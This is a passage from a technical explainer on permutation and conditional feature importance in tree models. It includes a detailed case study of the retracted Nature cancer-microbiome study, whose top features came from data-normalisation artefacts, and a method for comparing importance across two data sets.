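Another method replaces a feature with a knockoff and measures how much the error rises. A knockoff is an artificial version of the feature, generated without using the outcome, that has the same distribution and the same relationships with the other features. On the housing data, Borgonovo and colleagues also generated knockoffs on the normal scale, and ZN still scored 54 in the linear model, compared with 0.72 with shuffled residuals. Two methods meant to preserve the links between features can therefore give very different scores.

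Burk and colleagues compared ordinary shuffling with knockoffs on 5,000 simulated rows. The outcome was 2·x1 + x3 plus a little noise. The feature x2 had a 0.8 correlation with x1 but no effect of its own, and x4 was unrelated to the outcome and the other features.

| Feature | Forest, ordinary permutation importance | Forest, knockoffs |
|---|---|---|
| x1 (weight 2) | 6.67 | 3.06 |
| x2 (no effect, linked to x1) | 0.152 | 0.004 |
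| x3 (weight 1) | 1.82 | 1.87 |
| x4 (no effect) | 0.00002 | 0.0001 |

Ordinary shuffling gave x2 a score thousands of times higher than x4's, although neither affects the outcome. With knockoffs, x2's score was not significantly above zero. x1's score also fell by more than half, because x2 supplies much of the same information.

### Retraining without the feature

Drop-column importance also avoids impossible rows, because the second model is trained without the feature. Instead of deleting the column, the analyst can shuffle it in the training data before retraining. Shuffling makes the column useless for prediction, so the new model learns not to rely on it.

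Deleting a feature and shuffling it conditionally are meant to measure the same quantity. In the linear model, deleting x1 and retraining raises the error by β² times the variance that x1 has left once x2 is known. This increase is half the conditional score, and is about 0.017 at a correlation of 0.9. Conditional methods need only the original model and an estimate of how the features depend on each other. Retraining doesn't need that estimate but takes far more computation, since every feature requires a new model.

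Deleting a column can change how a forest builds its trees, as well as removing information. When Burk and colleagues deleted the useless x4 and retrained their forest, the error rose by 0.004, which was highly significant even after a correction for multiple tests. One likely cause is that the number of features the software considers at each split is the square root of the total, rounded down. That is two features with four columns but only one with three, so the second forest was a weaker kind of model. Shuffling the column before retraining avoids this, because the number of columns stays the same.

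### What a forest's score converges to

More data doesn't necessarily correct a permutation score. Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021) proved in *MDA for random forests* what the score approaches as the number of rows grows, assuming squared error and trees that become accurate. For Breiman's version and scikit-learn's, the limit is the sum of three nonnegative parts.

- The first part is the variance that the best possible model can no longer explain when the feature is missing. It is what conditional importance measures.
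- The second is the variance that the feature would account for if it kept its own distribution but had no relationship with the other features.
- The third measures how far the shuffle shifts the average prediction for given values of the other features. It is zero when the features are independent and tends to grow as they become more dependent.

Bénard and colleagues find no clear interpretation for the third part, but the ten-feature simulation shows its effect. When x2 is high, x1 is normally high as well. Shuffling x1 brings its average in those rows down to 0.5, so the predictions for them fall.

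| Part of x1's score | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance lost without x1 | 0.083 | 0.017 |
| Variance due to x1 if it were unrelated to the rest | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Shift caused by the shuffle | 0 | 0.067 |
| Total | 0.167 | 0.167 |

As the correlation rises, x1 carries less information of its own, and the third part grows by exactly the amount that the first part loses, so the linear model's score stays the same. The total is still meaningful here because the effects are additive. Bénard and colleagues show that, in that case, the whole score is twice the variance of the feature's own effect, which is a reasonable basis for a ranking.

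The result is worse when features are linked and also interact. In their example, five normally distributed features determine the outcome by this rule:

- when x3 is above 0, the outcome is 1.5 × x1 × x2
- when x3 is below 0, the outcome is x4 × x5

Noise makes up a tenth of the outcome's variance. The correlation is 0.9 between x1 and x2, and 0.6 between x4 and x5. The table gives results for a forest of 300 trees trained on 3,000 rows, as shares of the outcome's variance. The permutation scores are halved to make them comparable.

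| Feature | Variance lost without it | Limit of the permutation score | Permutation score in the forest | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x3 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| x4 and x5 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.10 and 0.09 | 0.08 |
| x1 and x2 | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

Individually, x1 and x2 are the least necessary features, because each can largely replace the other. But shuffling x1 often gives it the opposite sign to x2, which rarely happens in real rows and completely changes their product. In the forest, x1 and x2 rank above x4 and x5, and with unlimited data they would rank first.

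This proof assumes that the training data eventually covers every combination of feature values, so the forest predicts shuffled rows correctly without extrapolating. Real data sets often have empty regions, and prediction errors there add to the effect shown in the proof. Paillard and colleagues need a similar assumption for their own result on permutation importance.

The limit also depends on the software. One version of the importance measure in the R package randomForestSRC averages the predictions of the out-of-bag trees before it measures the error, and its limit lacks the second part. Two analysts with the same data and equally good forests can therefore get different rankings.

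Sobol-MDA, the corrected score in the table, removes a feature from the existing trees instead of shuffling it, and approaches only the first part.

1. Run every row down the tree. At a split on the feature of interest, send the row both ways, so that it may end up in several leaves.
2. To predict for an out-of-bag row, average the outcomes of the training rows that ended up in the same set of leaves.
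3. Average these predictions over the trees, and subtract the forest's ordinary out-of-bag error from the new error.

Sobol-MDA takes much less computation than retraining when there are many features, and it can also be more accurate. Bénard and colleagues simulated 200 features in five groups of 40, with a correlation of 0.8 within each group and an outcome that depended on one feature from each group. Sobol-MDA ranked those five features highest in 90% of the runs, and the randomForestSRC version did so in 33%. Breiman's version and a retraining method never did. Retraining estimates the right quantity, but the method tested here divided the 1,000 rows several times, which made its estimates too noisy.

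### A test for unreliable scores

Conditional methods and retraining are slow on large tables, so it helps to know whether the ordinary scores need replacing. *TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) proposes a test that measures how far shuffled rows lie from the training data a forest uses to make predictions for them.

1. Add a column of random numbers to the table and train the forest.
2. Shuffle one feature. For each shuffled row, find the training rows that share a leaf with it in any tree, and calculate the average distance to them.
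3. Do the same after shuffling the random column instead.
4. Subtract the second distance from the first for each row, and average the differences.
5. Swap the two distances at random within each row, recalculate the average, and repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of swaps that give a difference at least as extreme as the real one.

The random column is independent of everything else, so shuffling it creates no unusual rows. A low p-value means shuffling the feature of interest moves rows unusually far from the data.

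In a simulation with 500 rows and eight equally weighted features, two of the features had a correlation of 0.75. The test gave those two p-values of about 0.0001 to 0.0002, while the median for each independent feature was well above 0.5. With a correlation of 0.25, the p-values were mostly between 0.3 and 0.8, and the permutation scores were only slightly too high. The test also flagged a pair of features that were the sine and cosine of the same random angle. Each nearly determines the other, but their correlation is zero, so a check of correlations would have missed them.

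Foote and Krizanc also predicted the grape variety of 178 Italian wines from 13 measurements of each. The features with the lowest p-values, including the amino acid proline and the alcohol content, ranked among the most important. Their ordinary scores also exceeded their conditional scores by the most.

A low p-value does not measure how wrong an importance score is. The distances also depend on the units of measurement, so features should be on a common scale. The test fails in tables with many columns, where all distances become similar. With 50 to 150 rows, the p-values of dependent features rose towards those of independent ones as the number of features grew to 250, and other ways of measuring distance did not solve this.

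Foote and Krizanc address the problem by combining the features into a few components before training. For a prostate cancer data set with 630 genes and 102 training samples, they used seven components. The three with the lowest p-values also had the largest gaps between ordinary and conditional scores, but with only 34 test samples the evidence was weak. After the features are combined, the importance scores describe groups of genes, so the test can't show which gene matters.

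### Marginal and conditional importance

Even without extrapolation errors, some disagreement about linked features would remain, because researchers differ on what an importance score should measure. Researchers often call ordinary permutation importance "marginal" because the shuffle ignores the other features. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) instead uses "marginal" for how much a feature helps when it is the only one in the model. These definitions give very different results in the ten-feature simulation. The table halves the two permutation scores to put the results on one scale.

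| What the score measures | x1, correlation 0 | x1, correlation 0.9 | x10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by the feature alone | 0.083 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Ordinary permutation importance, correct model | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.19 |
| Conditional importance | 0.083 | 0.017 | 0.19 |

At a correlation of 0.9, x1 is the better choice for someone who can measure only one feature, but x10 is more important by the other two definitions.

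Strobl and colleagues argue that most applications need conditional importance. In their example, hospitals with higher rates of complications after surgery also have higher death rates, because they treat more severe cases. The association disappears among patients who were equally ill, so the complication rate adds little or nothing to the prediction once the data include severity. An ordinary shuffle breaks a feature's links with both the outcome and the other features, so Strobl and colleagues conclude that a positive score could come from breaking either link.

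Shuffling a feature that the model ignores changes nothing, however strongly that feature is linked to others. Nicodemus and colleagues, a group that included Strobl, reran the twelve-feature simulation with all the weights set to zero, so that no feature affected the outcome. The ordinary scores of the four correlated features were only about 0.014 higher than those of the rest. Links between features substantially raise the scores only when at least one of the linked features helps to predict the outcome.

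*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) argues that permutation importance is in theory a conditional measure. Training filters out features that add nothing to the others, so they score zero in the best possible model. This explains which features should score zero, but not how high the others should score. Real forests also don't filter perfectly. Burk and colleagues' useless x2, for example, scored 0.152.

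In their main simulation, with the original weights, Nicodemus and colleagues used 2,000 rows and 500 repeats. The ordinary permutation scores fell between the results of two kinds of regression, one that uses each feature alone and one that uses all twelve together. They write that whether the higher scores of correlated features are a bias or an advantage depends on the application. People tend to inherit neighbouring positions in the genome together, so the variants at those positions are correlated. A genome-wide study may find high scores for a cluster of variants near the one that causes a disease, and the cluster shows where to look. Conditional importance would lower the scores of all of them, since each adds little to the others. Nicodemus and colleagues consider it more suitable for small studies that try to separate influential features from those merely correlated with them.

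They also found the conditional method too slow for large data sets and ran it on only 500 of their 2,000 rows. In their results it scored the independent features x5 and x6 higher than the correlated x1 and x2, although all four have weights of the same size, and they call this inflation. Strobl and colleagues had found nearly equal scores for the four features and counted that as a success.

Both papers compare the scores with the weights in the equation, but a conditional score is not supposed to match the weights. Once the other three correlated features are known, x1 keeps only about 13% of its variance, so its correct conditional score is about 6.6, compared with 50 for x5. The unequal scores that Nicodemus and colleagues found are closer to these values. The nearly equal scores in the 2008 study probably arose because the grid was too coarse to hold the other features fixed.

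*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) argues that conditional permutation can seriously underestimate the importance of highly correlated features, and that holding many features fixed requires large cells, where shuffling can still cause extrapolation. Its alternative moves each feature only a short distance from its real value and records how the prediction changes. Borgonovo and colleagues tried two such scores on the ten-feature simulation at a correlation of 0.9. One was far from the true conditional values. The other gave x1 and x2 the same importance as x3, x4 and x5, which is wrong for a conditional score but matches the weights.

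Bénard and colleagues recommend different scores for different purposes. For a short list of inputs to an accurate model, which should include only one of two strongly correlated influential features, they recommend conditional importance. For a full ranking that lets experts investigate every influential feature, they favour Shapley effects, which divide shared information among the features that carry it. Both correlated features should stay in this ranking because they may be distinct physical quantities.

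*Relative Feature Importance* (2020) proposes a score that keeps a feature's relationship with a set of other features chosen by the analyst and breaks the rest. The score equals conditional importance when the set contains all the other features, and ordinary permutation importance when the set is empty. In the hospital example, holding only severity fixed would show whether the complication rate helps to predict deaths among equally ill patients. Relationships outside the chosen set are still broken, so the score can still involve some extrapolation.

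## A retracted cancer study whose top features came from data processing

The remedies described so far correct the trees or the score, but sometimes the data table itself is wrong. A dataset artefact is a pattern that comes from how people collected or processed the data rather than from what they are studying. If an artefact correlates with the outcome, a model will use it, and an accurate importance score will rank it near the top. This happened in a study of microbes in tumours that *Nature* published in 2020 and retracted in 2024.

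### Microbial DNA in 17,625 samples

Human papillomavirus can cause cervical cancer, and the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* can cause stomach cancer. In *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach*, Poore, Kopylova and colleagues (2020) searched for microbes in 33 types of cancer. They used The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large collection of DNA and RNA sequences from tumours, normal tissue and blood. It was meant for studying human genes, but sequencing also picks up the DNA of any microbes in a sample.

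A sequencing machine produces millions of short stretches of genetic sequence, called reads. Poore and colleagues built prediction models from reads in four steps.

1. Keep the reads that did not match the human genome, which were 7.2% of the total.
2. Compare them with a database of 59,974 microbial genomes, using a program called Kraken, and count the matches for each genus (a group of related species). This gives a table of 17,625 samples and 1,993 genera.
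3. Normalise the counts. One program converts them to a logarithmic scale, and another removes differences between sequencing centres, machines and hospitals.
4. For each cancer type, train a gradient boosting model on 70% of the samples to distinguish it from all the others, and test the model on the remaining 30%.

Step 3 dealt with the known problem of batch effects, which are differences in the data that come from how laboratories handle samples, not from biology.

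Poore and colleagues proposed a new kind of cancer test based on microbial DNA in blood, and some of them started a company to develop it. Most of the models were 95% to 100% accurate, according to *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (Gihawi, Ge and colleagues, 2023). The retraction notice later cited this reanalysis.

They also read the importance scores as a sign that the models had found real biology. The top feature for cervical cancer was the genus that includes human papillomavirus, and the second-ranked feature for liver cancer was the genus that includes the hepatitis B virus.

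Poore and colleagues do not name the importance measure, only the two R packages they used, gbm and caret. For boosted trees, both packages by default report what gbm calls relative influence, which is Friedman's split importance. The published scores also run into the thousands, as sums of loss reductions can, whereas a permutation score based on accuracy can't exceed 1. The ranking was therefore almost certainly split importance, calculated on the training rows.

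### Human DNA counted as bacteria

Gihawi and colleagues downloaded 1,255 of the original samples, from bladder, breast, and head and neck cancers, and found that most of the "bacterial" reads were human.

Human reads can fail to match the human genome because they contain errors or mutations, or because older versions of the genome had gaps. When Gihawi and colleagues compared the leftover reads with a newer, complete human genome, they found another 1.4 to 3.3 million human reads per sample on average.

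Kraken then classified these reads using a database that included thousands of draft bacterial genomes. Such unfinished genomes sometimes contain stretches of human DNA labelled as bacterial. The database did not include the human genome, so a human read could match only the mislabelled stretches. The table shows the average reads per sample for the three most abundant genera that the original study reported in bladder cancer.

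| Genus | Original study | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| *Streptococcus* | 560,000 | 36 |
| *Mycobacterium* | 411,000 | 6 |
| *Staphylococcus* | 241,000 | 266 |

To check the explanation, Gihawi and colleagues compared the leftover reads from one bladder tumour with a database of only *Streptococcus* genomes, including drafts. About 1.4 million read pairs matched, and 98.1% of the matching reads also matched the human genome. After they added the human genome to the database, the number of matches fell to 10,792.

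A column labelled *Streptococcus* therefore measured mostly human DNA. But the genera that the models ranked highest were often not abundant. Nearly half of those for bladder cancer averaged fewer than ten reads per sample even in the original counts, so they must have gained their predictive power at a later step.

### A shrimp virus as the top feature

The clearest case is the model for adrenocortical carcinoma, a rare cancer of the adrenal gland. Its top feature was *Hepandensovirus*, a genus of viruses that infect shrimp and other crustaceans. Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer (2023) report in *Caution regarding the specificities of pan-cancer microbial structure* that the virus had an importance score of 9,431, while the next feature had 973.

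Of the 17,625 samples, 17,624 had no *Hepandensovirus* reads, and one had two. The raw counts therefore couldn't distinguish tumour types. Normalisation turned the zeros into positive numbers that varied between samples. Of the 79 adrenocortical tumours, 71 received the value 3.078874655, and only 77 other samples had a value that low.

| | Adrenocortical tumours (79) | All other samples (17,546) |
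|---|---|---|
| Any *Hepandensovirus* reads in the raw data | 0 | 1 |
| Normalised value of 3.078874655 or less | 71 | 77 |

A tree needs one split to use this. The rule "at most 3.078874655" finds 90% of the adrenocortical tumours and wrongly includes 0.4% of the other samples.

The split lowered impurity even more because Poore and colleagues repeated the rows of the rarer class during training until the two classes were the same size. For adrenocortical carcinoma, this meant up to 230 copies of each tumour. With the classes balanced, a single split at that value lowers the Gini impurity from 0.5 to about 0.10 on the counts in the table. Because of shrinkage, later trees can split on the virus again and add to its score.

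In an early reply to the critics, Poore and colleagues argued that the difference in normalised values was only 0.006 and not significant. But a tree uses only the order of the values, so a gap of 0.006 separates two groups as well as a gap of 6.

The model's results on the held-out samples gave no reason for suspicion. It found 22 of the 23 adrenocortical tumours (95.65%) and correctly excluded 99.8% of the other tumours.

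The same problem occurred with *Thiorhodospira*, a genus of bacteria, in data on a rare kidney cancer. The data had 51 tumour samples and 41 normal tissue samples. Its raw count was zero in 85 of the 92 samples and one in the other seven, four of them tumours and three normal. After normalisation, the tumour and normal samples had almost completely separate ranges of values, and *Thiorhodospira* became the top feature for telling them apart in several versions of the model.

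Other top features were just as unlikely. In the version of the data with the strictest filter against contamination, the top feature for cervical cancer was a genus of grapevine viruses, for prostate cancer a genus from hydrothermal vents in the sea, and for a cancer of the eye bacteria that cause disease in coral. In the same data, the top feature for liver cancer was the genus of the hepatitis B virus, which does cause that cancer. A real cause of cancer and a product of the normalisation can both get a high score, so the score alone can't distinguish them.

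Gihawi and colleagues then tested how well the models performed on such columns alone. They selected 12,803 tumours and 66 genera for which every raw count was zero, filled the table with the normalised values, and trained the classifiers with the original code. Half of the 32 models found at least 94% of the cancers they were trained to recognise. Fourteen had an AUC at least as high as the original models'.

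### How a zero can reveal the type of cancer

Gihawi and colleagues write that they don't know exactly where the normalisation went wrong. Two explanations are plausible, and both may be partly right.

One is that the zeros took on information about the rest of the sample. A logarithm of zero does not exist, so programs add a small constant to the counts before taking logarithms, and the result then depends on what the sample's other values are. Austin and Korem (2025), in *Compositional transformations can reasonably introduce phenotype-associated values into sparse features*, show this with a common transformation that divides each value by the sample's geometric mean and takes the logarithm. They simulated 100 samples in two groups, with one genus that was absent from all of them. The typical geometric mean was 0.018 in one group and 0.0009 in the other. With a constant of 0.000001, the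 absent genus gets these values:

ln(0.000001 / 0.018) = −9.8

ln(0.000001 / 0.0009) = −6.8

The empty column now separates the groups perfectly, although the calculation never used the group labels. Austin and Korem applied the same transformation to the four genera that Gihawi and colleagues had highlighted. Three of them, including *Hepandensovirus* and *Thiorhodospira*, came out with different values in the cancer in question. They conclude that such values don't prove an error. They add that nobody should interpret *Hepandensovirus* as relevant to tumours, and that they did not validate the original study. (Both had been co-authors of the original team's 2024 reply.)

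The other explanation is that the adjustment for laboratories and hospitals gave different cancer types different values. The atlas did not spread its cancers evenly across centres, and a single centre sequenced all the samples of some cancers. Raising or lowering every value from a centre therefore shifts the values for particular cancers, including values that began as zeros. This would more easily explain why 71 tumours share a value to nine decimal places, because a fixed adjustment for a group would be the same for every tumour in it, while a summary of the whole sample would normally vary between tumours.

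Tonkin-Hill (2023), in *Supervised normalisation can bias microbiome analyses*, simulated this kind of adjustment with 200 samples in four batches and an invented disease that had no effect on the counts. Normalisation added no obvious signal when he assigned the disease at random, but when he made it more common in some batches than in others, the normalised samples clustered by disease. His simulation gave the program the disease labels, whereas Poore and colleagues gave it only the type of sample, such as tumour or blood. He notes that sample type was also correlated with hospital and sequencing centre, so the same effect is possible but not proven.

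### Why held-out rows confirm the artefact

Permutation importance on held-out rows exposed the random columns in the Titanic forest, but it would not have exposed the shrimp virus as an artefact. The data were normalised before the split into training and test rows, so the held-out tumours contain the same artefacts as the training tumours.

The numbers for *Hepandensovirus* show how well it would have done on the test. Suppose a model uses only the rule above, and we score it by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of adrenocortical tumours and the share of other samples that it classifies correctly. A random set of held-out rows should contain the same proportions as the whole table.

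1. Before the shuffle, the model is right for 89.9% of the adrenocortical tumours and 99.6% of the other samples, so its balanced accuracy is about 0.95.
2. Shuffling the column spreads the low values at random over all the samples. The model now finds only about 0.8% of the adrenocortical tumours and is right for about 99.2% of the others, so its balanced accuracy is 0.50.
3. The permutation importance is 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45. The highest possible value is 0.50.

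This score correctly describes the model, which depends on the column, and the column predicts the cancer type in this table. The only error is to interpret the score as evidence about shrimp viruses in adrenal tumours.

The corrected scores from the earlier sections would fail in the same way. Scoring splits on unseen rows removes credit for chance patterns, but the marks left by data processing also appear in the unseen rows. SHAP would attribute a large share of each prediction to the virus. Averaging many models would make the ranking more stable but no more accurate. The virus's conditional importance might be low, but only because other columns carry similar marks and can substitute for it.

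In a stricter test, Poore and colleagues divided the raw counts into two halves, normalised each separately, trained a model on each and tested it on the other. The performance was very similar. Separate normalisation prevents one half from influencing the other, but they had given both halves the same mix of cancer types and sequencing centres. Any link between centre and cancer was therefore the same in both, so the adjustment could produce similar artefacts in each.

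They also repeated the analysis with a second program for identifying microbes and again found no major differences. For the atlas samples, that program started from reads that Kraken had already labelled as microbial, and its counts then went through the same kind of normalisation.

The raw data exposed the problem. Comparing the shrimp virus's column before and after normalisation is enough to show that the virus was never there, and anyone who knows what the feature names mean has a reason to make that comparison.

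### Data leakage

Researchers call errors of this kind data leakage. A model's test results are too good because information that it should not have has reached it, through the test rows or through a feature that stands in for the outcome. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who maintain a list of published cases in Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, distinguish three main types:

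- The training and test rows are not properly separated, for example because someone processed them together.
- The model uses a feature that it should not have, such as a proxy for the outcome.
- The test rows do not represent the cases that the scientific claim is about.

The normalised atlas data may have all three problems. The rows were normalised together, the marks this left were proxies for cancer type, and the claim was about patients everywhere, not just those in the atlas. Whether the *Hepandensovirus* values count as leakage is disputed, because Austin and Korem's first explanation would not involve leakage.

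In a smaller part of the study, Poore and colleagues sequenced new blood samples from 100 cancer patients and 69 healthy people. This time they gave the normalisation program each person's diagnosis so that it would preserve the differences between the groups. They then tested the models by leaving out one sample at a time, but the program had already used the diagnosis of every test sample to adjust the data. The program also removed the effect of sex, which is linked to diagnosis because only men get prostate cancer. These are the two conditions under which Tonkin-Hill's simulation produced a false signal. How much they raised the accuracy here is unknown.

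Kapoor and Narayanan's latest count, from May 2024, lists 41 papers that found leakage in 30 fields, affecting 648 studies. Their first survey covered 17 fields. Ten of the 41 papers mention processing the training and test rows together. In Normal Tech's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, they suspect the total is a vast underestimate, because reviewers who look for leakage systematically often find it in most of the studies they sample. The count includes only cases that someone has checked, and many fields have had few checks.

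One of Kapoor and Narayanan's own examples involves tree ensembles. Several prominent papers had reported that complex models, including random forests, predicted civil wars much better than logistic regression, an older and simpler method. In one of these papers, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test rows together. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected this and similar errors, the complex models were not substantially better.

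### The original team's defence

Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues (2024) defended the study in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*. (Sepich-Poore was the first author of the 2020 paper, under the surname Poore.) They pointed out that the normalisation of the atlas data had never used the cancer type. They also trained models within each of seven sequencing centres, separately on raw and normalised counts, and found equivalent performance and significantly similar feature rankings.

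This is good evidence that the models did not need the normalisation to be accurate, but it doesn't validate the individual features. No tree can split on a column of zeros, so no model trained on raw counts can have ranked *Hepandensovirus*. It also doesn't show that the remaining signal comes from microbes in the tumours, because the raw counts contained the misclassified human reads, and samples sequenced at the same centre still came from different hospitals and parts of the body.

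Sepich-Poore and colleagues found human sequences in only 583 of the 59,963 genomes in their database, or about 1%. Removing every genus with such a genome made little difference to the models. They attribute the fall in read counts to the newer human genome, which did not exist when they did the original work. But the share of contaminated genomes is a poor guide to the share of wrong reads, because millions of human reads can match a few mislabelled stretches of sequence. The two sides agree that stricter removal of human DNA leaves far fewer microbial reads.

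Sepich-Poore and colleagues also rebuilt the data with stricter filters and kept only 294 genera with known links to humans. Models could still distinguish the cancer types, with an average balanced accuracy of 82.5% on whole-genome tumour samples. They concede that correcting for centre and hospital could in theory have indirectly added information about cancer type to the data, but they consider the practical effect minimal because the raw and normalised data gave similar results.

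### Retraction and later work

*Nature* retracted the paper on 26 June 2024, four months after this reply. Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn research, reports that other papers had cited it 610 times. The editors wrote that expert review of the criticisms and replies had confirmed that some findings were affected and that the conclusions based on them "are no longer supported". All the authors agreed to the retraction.

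Gihawi and colleagues list more than a dozen studies that had reused the data. One of them, in *Nature Communications*, had used it to predict patients' survival and response to drugs. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin (2025), in *Retraction Note*, withdrew that paper after they reanalysed their data with an updated method and could not reproduce the results. A team that downloads a processed table also gets its artefacts, and may never see the raw counts that would reveal them.

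Whether each cancer has its own microbes is still an open question. *Interkingdom microbiome physiology in colorectal cancer*, a 2026 review, describes the dispute over samples with very little microbial DNA as unresolved. *Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability* (Ma, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared two newer microbial tables that different teams, one of them Sepich-Poore's, had made from the atlas with stricter filters. The tables agreed significantly on which samples contained a species for about 62% of the species and cancer type pairs.

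The two tables did less well at detecting known infections. Both were accurate for human papillomavirus but poor at detecting *Helicobacter pylori* in stomach cancer and hepatitis B in liver cancer. One table detected the Epstein–Barr virus in stomach tumours with moderate accuracy, and the other did not detect it in any.

Ma and colleagues conclude from the agreement that the microbial patterns of the cancer types are biological and not a product of the processing, but the agreement only partly supports this. It shows that the patterns do not depend on one team's software. However, both teams started from the same tumours, so anything that a hospital or sequencing centre added to the samples is in both tables. Showing that the patterns come from the tumours requires patients from other hospitals, with samples sequenced elsewhere. A bacterial signature of colorectal cancer has since passed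 this kind of test.

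## How to test whether a feature matters equally in two data sets

Testing whether a feature matters beyond one data set requires a second one, ideally collected by other people in another place. Comparing the two rankings by eye isn't enough, because rankings also differ by chance and a feature's score depends on how much the feature varies among the cases. Researchers have run versions of a stricter test on detectors of AI-written text, a hospital model for kidney injury and gut bacteria in colorectal cancer. The full test for two data sets, A and B, has four steps.

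1. Compute every feature in the same way in both data sets.
2. Train a model on A and another on B, and score each of them on held-out rows of A and of B. This gives a table with four cells.
3. Compute the importance of every feature in every cell, with repeated shuffles and repeated training.
4. Compare the agreement between A and B with the agreement between resamples of a single data set.

### Making the features comparable

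Two columns with the same name may hold different quantities. Angelakis (2026), in *REDE*, compared gene activity in tumours and in normal tissue from the same patients, using nine public data sets, three each for pancreatic, breast and lung cancer. Six data sets stored the measurements on a logarithmic scale and three stored raw intensities. On the logarithmic scale an intensity of 1,000 becomes about 10, so a tree trained on logarithms that splits at 8 would send nearly all the raw values down the same branch. Angelakis converted the raw values to logarithms and kept only the genes measured in all three data sets for a cancer. He did not adjust the data sets to each other, because that would have let information pass between them.

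Missing values can also distort the comparison. In *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, Golchian and Wright (2025) trained XGBoost to predict the quality of 1,599 red wines, then deleted 40% of the values and filled the gaps with column averages. The squared error rose only from 0.41 to 0.48, but the importance of alcohol, the leading feature, fell sharply. If a column is complete in A but has many gaps in B, filling them with averages can make the feature look less important in B.

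The two models should also train on the same number of rows. A model with less data may miss a weak feature that a larger sample would reveal.

### The four cells

Each round of the test randomly splits data sets A and B into training and held-out parts, trains one model on each training part, and scores both models on both held-out parts, so the two models are always compared on the same rows. When the models are scored on B, the one trained on A is the transported model and the one trained on B is the refitted model.

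| | Scored on held-out rows of A | Scored on held-out rows of B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on A | A on A | A on B (transported) |
| Trained on B | B on A (transported) | B on B (refitted) |

It is best to check how well the models predict in each cell before reading any importance scores, and to choose an error measure that suits models applied to a different data set. Angelakis trained logistic regressions on one breast cancer data set and applied them unchanged to another. The models that used all the selected genes had AUCs of 0.989 to 0.994, so they almost always ranked tumours above normal tissue. Yet they classified every normal sample as a tumour, because the cut-off learned on the first data set didn't fit the second. Shuffling a useful gene in such a model may leave every sample classified as a tumour, in which case accuracy would stay the same but AUC would still fall.

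### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. A feature has a permutation importance of 0.12 when the model trains and is scored on A, and 0.03 when it trains and is scored on B. Each score has a standard error of 0.02, which is the typical distance between the score and the average that many repetitions of the study would give. The difference is 0.09, and its standard error is

√(0.02² + 0.02²) = 0.028

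The difference is about 3.2 times its standard error. If the feature were equally important in both data sets, a difference at least this large would appear in fewer than one study in a hundred, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Testing each score separately against zero doesn't show whether the two scores differ. Suppose the scores were 0.05 in data set A and 0.03 in data set B, each with a standard error of 0.02. The score in A would be 2.5 standard errors above zero, which counts as significant, and the score in B would be 1.5 above, which doesn't. But the difference of 0.02 is smaller than its standard error, so there would be little evidence that the feature matters more in A.

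### The same relation with a different score

A feature's importance can differ significantly between two data sets even when the feature is related to the outcome in the same way in both. In the linear models of earlier sections, a feature's permutation importance was twice its squared coefficient times its variance, so halving its standard deviation divides its importance by four. Suppose the feature in the example is age, with a standard deviation of 10 years in A and 5 years in B. If each year of age adds 0.0245 to the outcome in both data sets, we get the example's scores of 2 × 0.0245² × 100 = 0.12 in A and 2 × 0.0245² × 25 = 0.03 in B.

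The transported models can reveal this. Let the feature's coefficient be a in A and b in B, and let v be its variance in B. The mismatch between the coefficients adds (a − b)²v to the error of A's model on B. After a shuffle, the feature adds (a² + b²)v instead. The importance is the difference:

importance of A on B = 2 × a × b × v

The same formula gives the other cells, using the variance in the data set that supplies the held-out rows. In the table, the feature has a coefficient of 1 and a variance of 1 in A. The formula doesn't apply to the last case, because its features are copies of each other. Those scores follow from the earlier arithmetic for a copied feature.

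| Situation in B | A on A | A on B | B on A | B on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same relation, same spread | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Same relation, half the spread | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Half the coefficient, same spread | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| No relation | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opposite direction | 2 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| Same relation, but B's model uses a copy of the feature | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

If the scores depend only on which data set supplies the held-out rows, as when the feature has half the spread in one data set, the relation is the same and the mix of cases differs. If they depend only on which data set supplied the training rows, one model has probably used another feature as a substitute. A training set too small to reveal the feature's effect would also produce this pattern.

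If a feature raises the prediction in data set A but lowers it in data set B, the reversal is easy to miss because importance scores don't show direction. A model trained and tested on A gives the feature the same importance as a model trained and tested on B. The conflict appears only when each model is tested on the other data set. The feature then gets a negative score, because shuffling it improves the predictions. Such reversals occur in real data. Among genes whose activity differed significantly between tumour and normal tissue in two of Angelakis's data sets, 85.6% to 98.7% changed in the same direction, depending on the pair, and the rest changed in opposite directions.

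In the age example, the model trained on B should give age an importance of about 0.12 on A if only the spread differs, and about 0.06 if the coefficient is half as large in B. With standard errors of 0.02, you may need more data to tell these apart. Tree ensembles will not match the formula exactly, especially when features interact or correlate.

### Adjusting for a different mix of cases

Analysts can also test the explanation by reweighting. If A has patients of all ages and B has mostly middle-aged ones, they can give the middle-aged patients in A more weight, draw the shuffled ages from the weighted distribution, and compute the importance again. A fall from 0.12 to about 0.03 would mean that the difference in ages explains the gap. Reweighting works better from the wider data set to the narrower one, because weights can't add elderly patients whom B never included.

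Covariate shift means that the features are distributed differently in two populations but the outcome depends on them in the same way. *Floodgate* (2020) includes a weighted method for inferring importance in another population under covariate shift when the ratio between the two feature distributions is known. *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift* (2026) deals with estimates for a population known only through summaries, such as the averages of its features.

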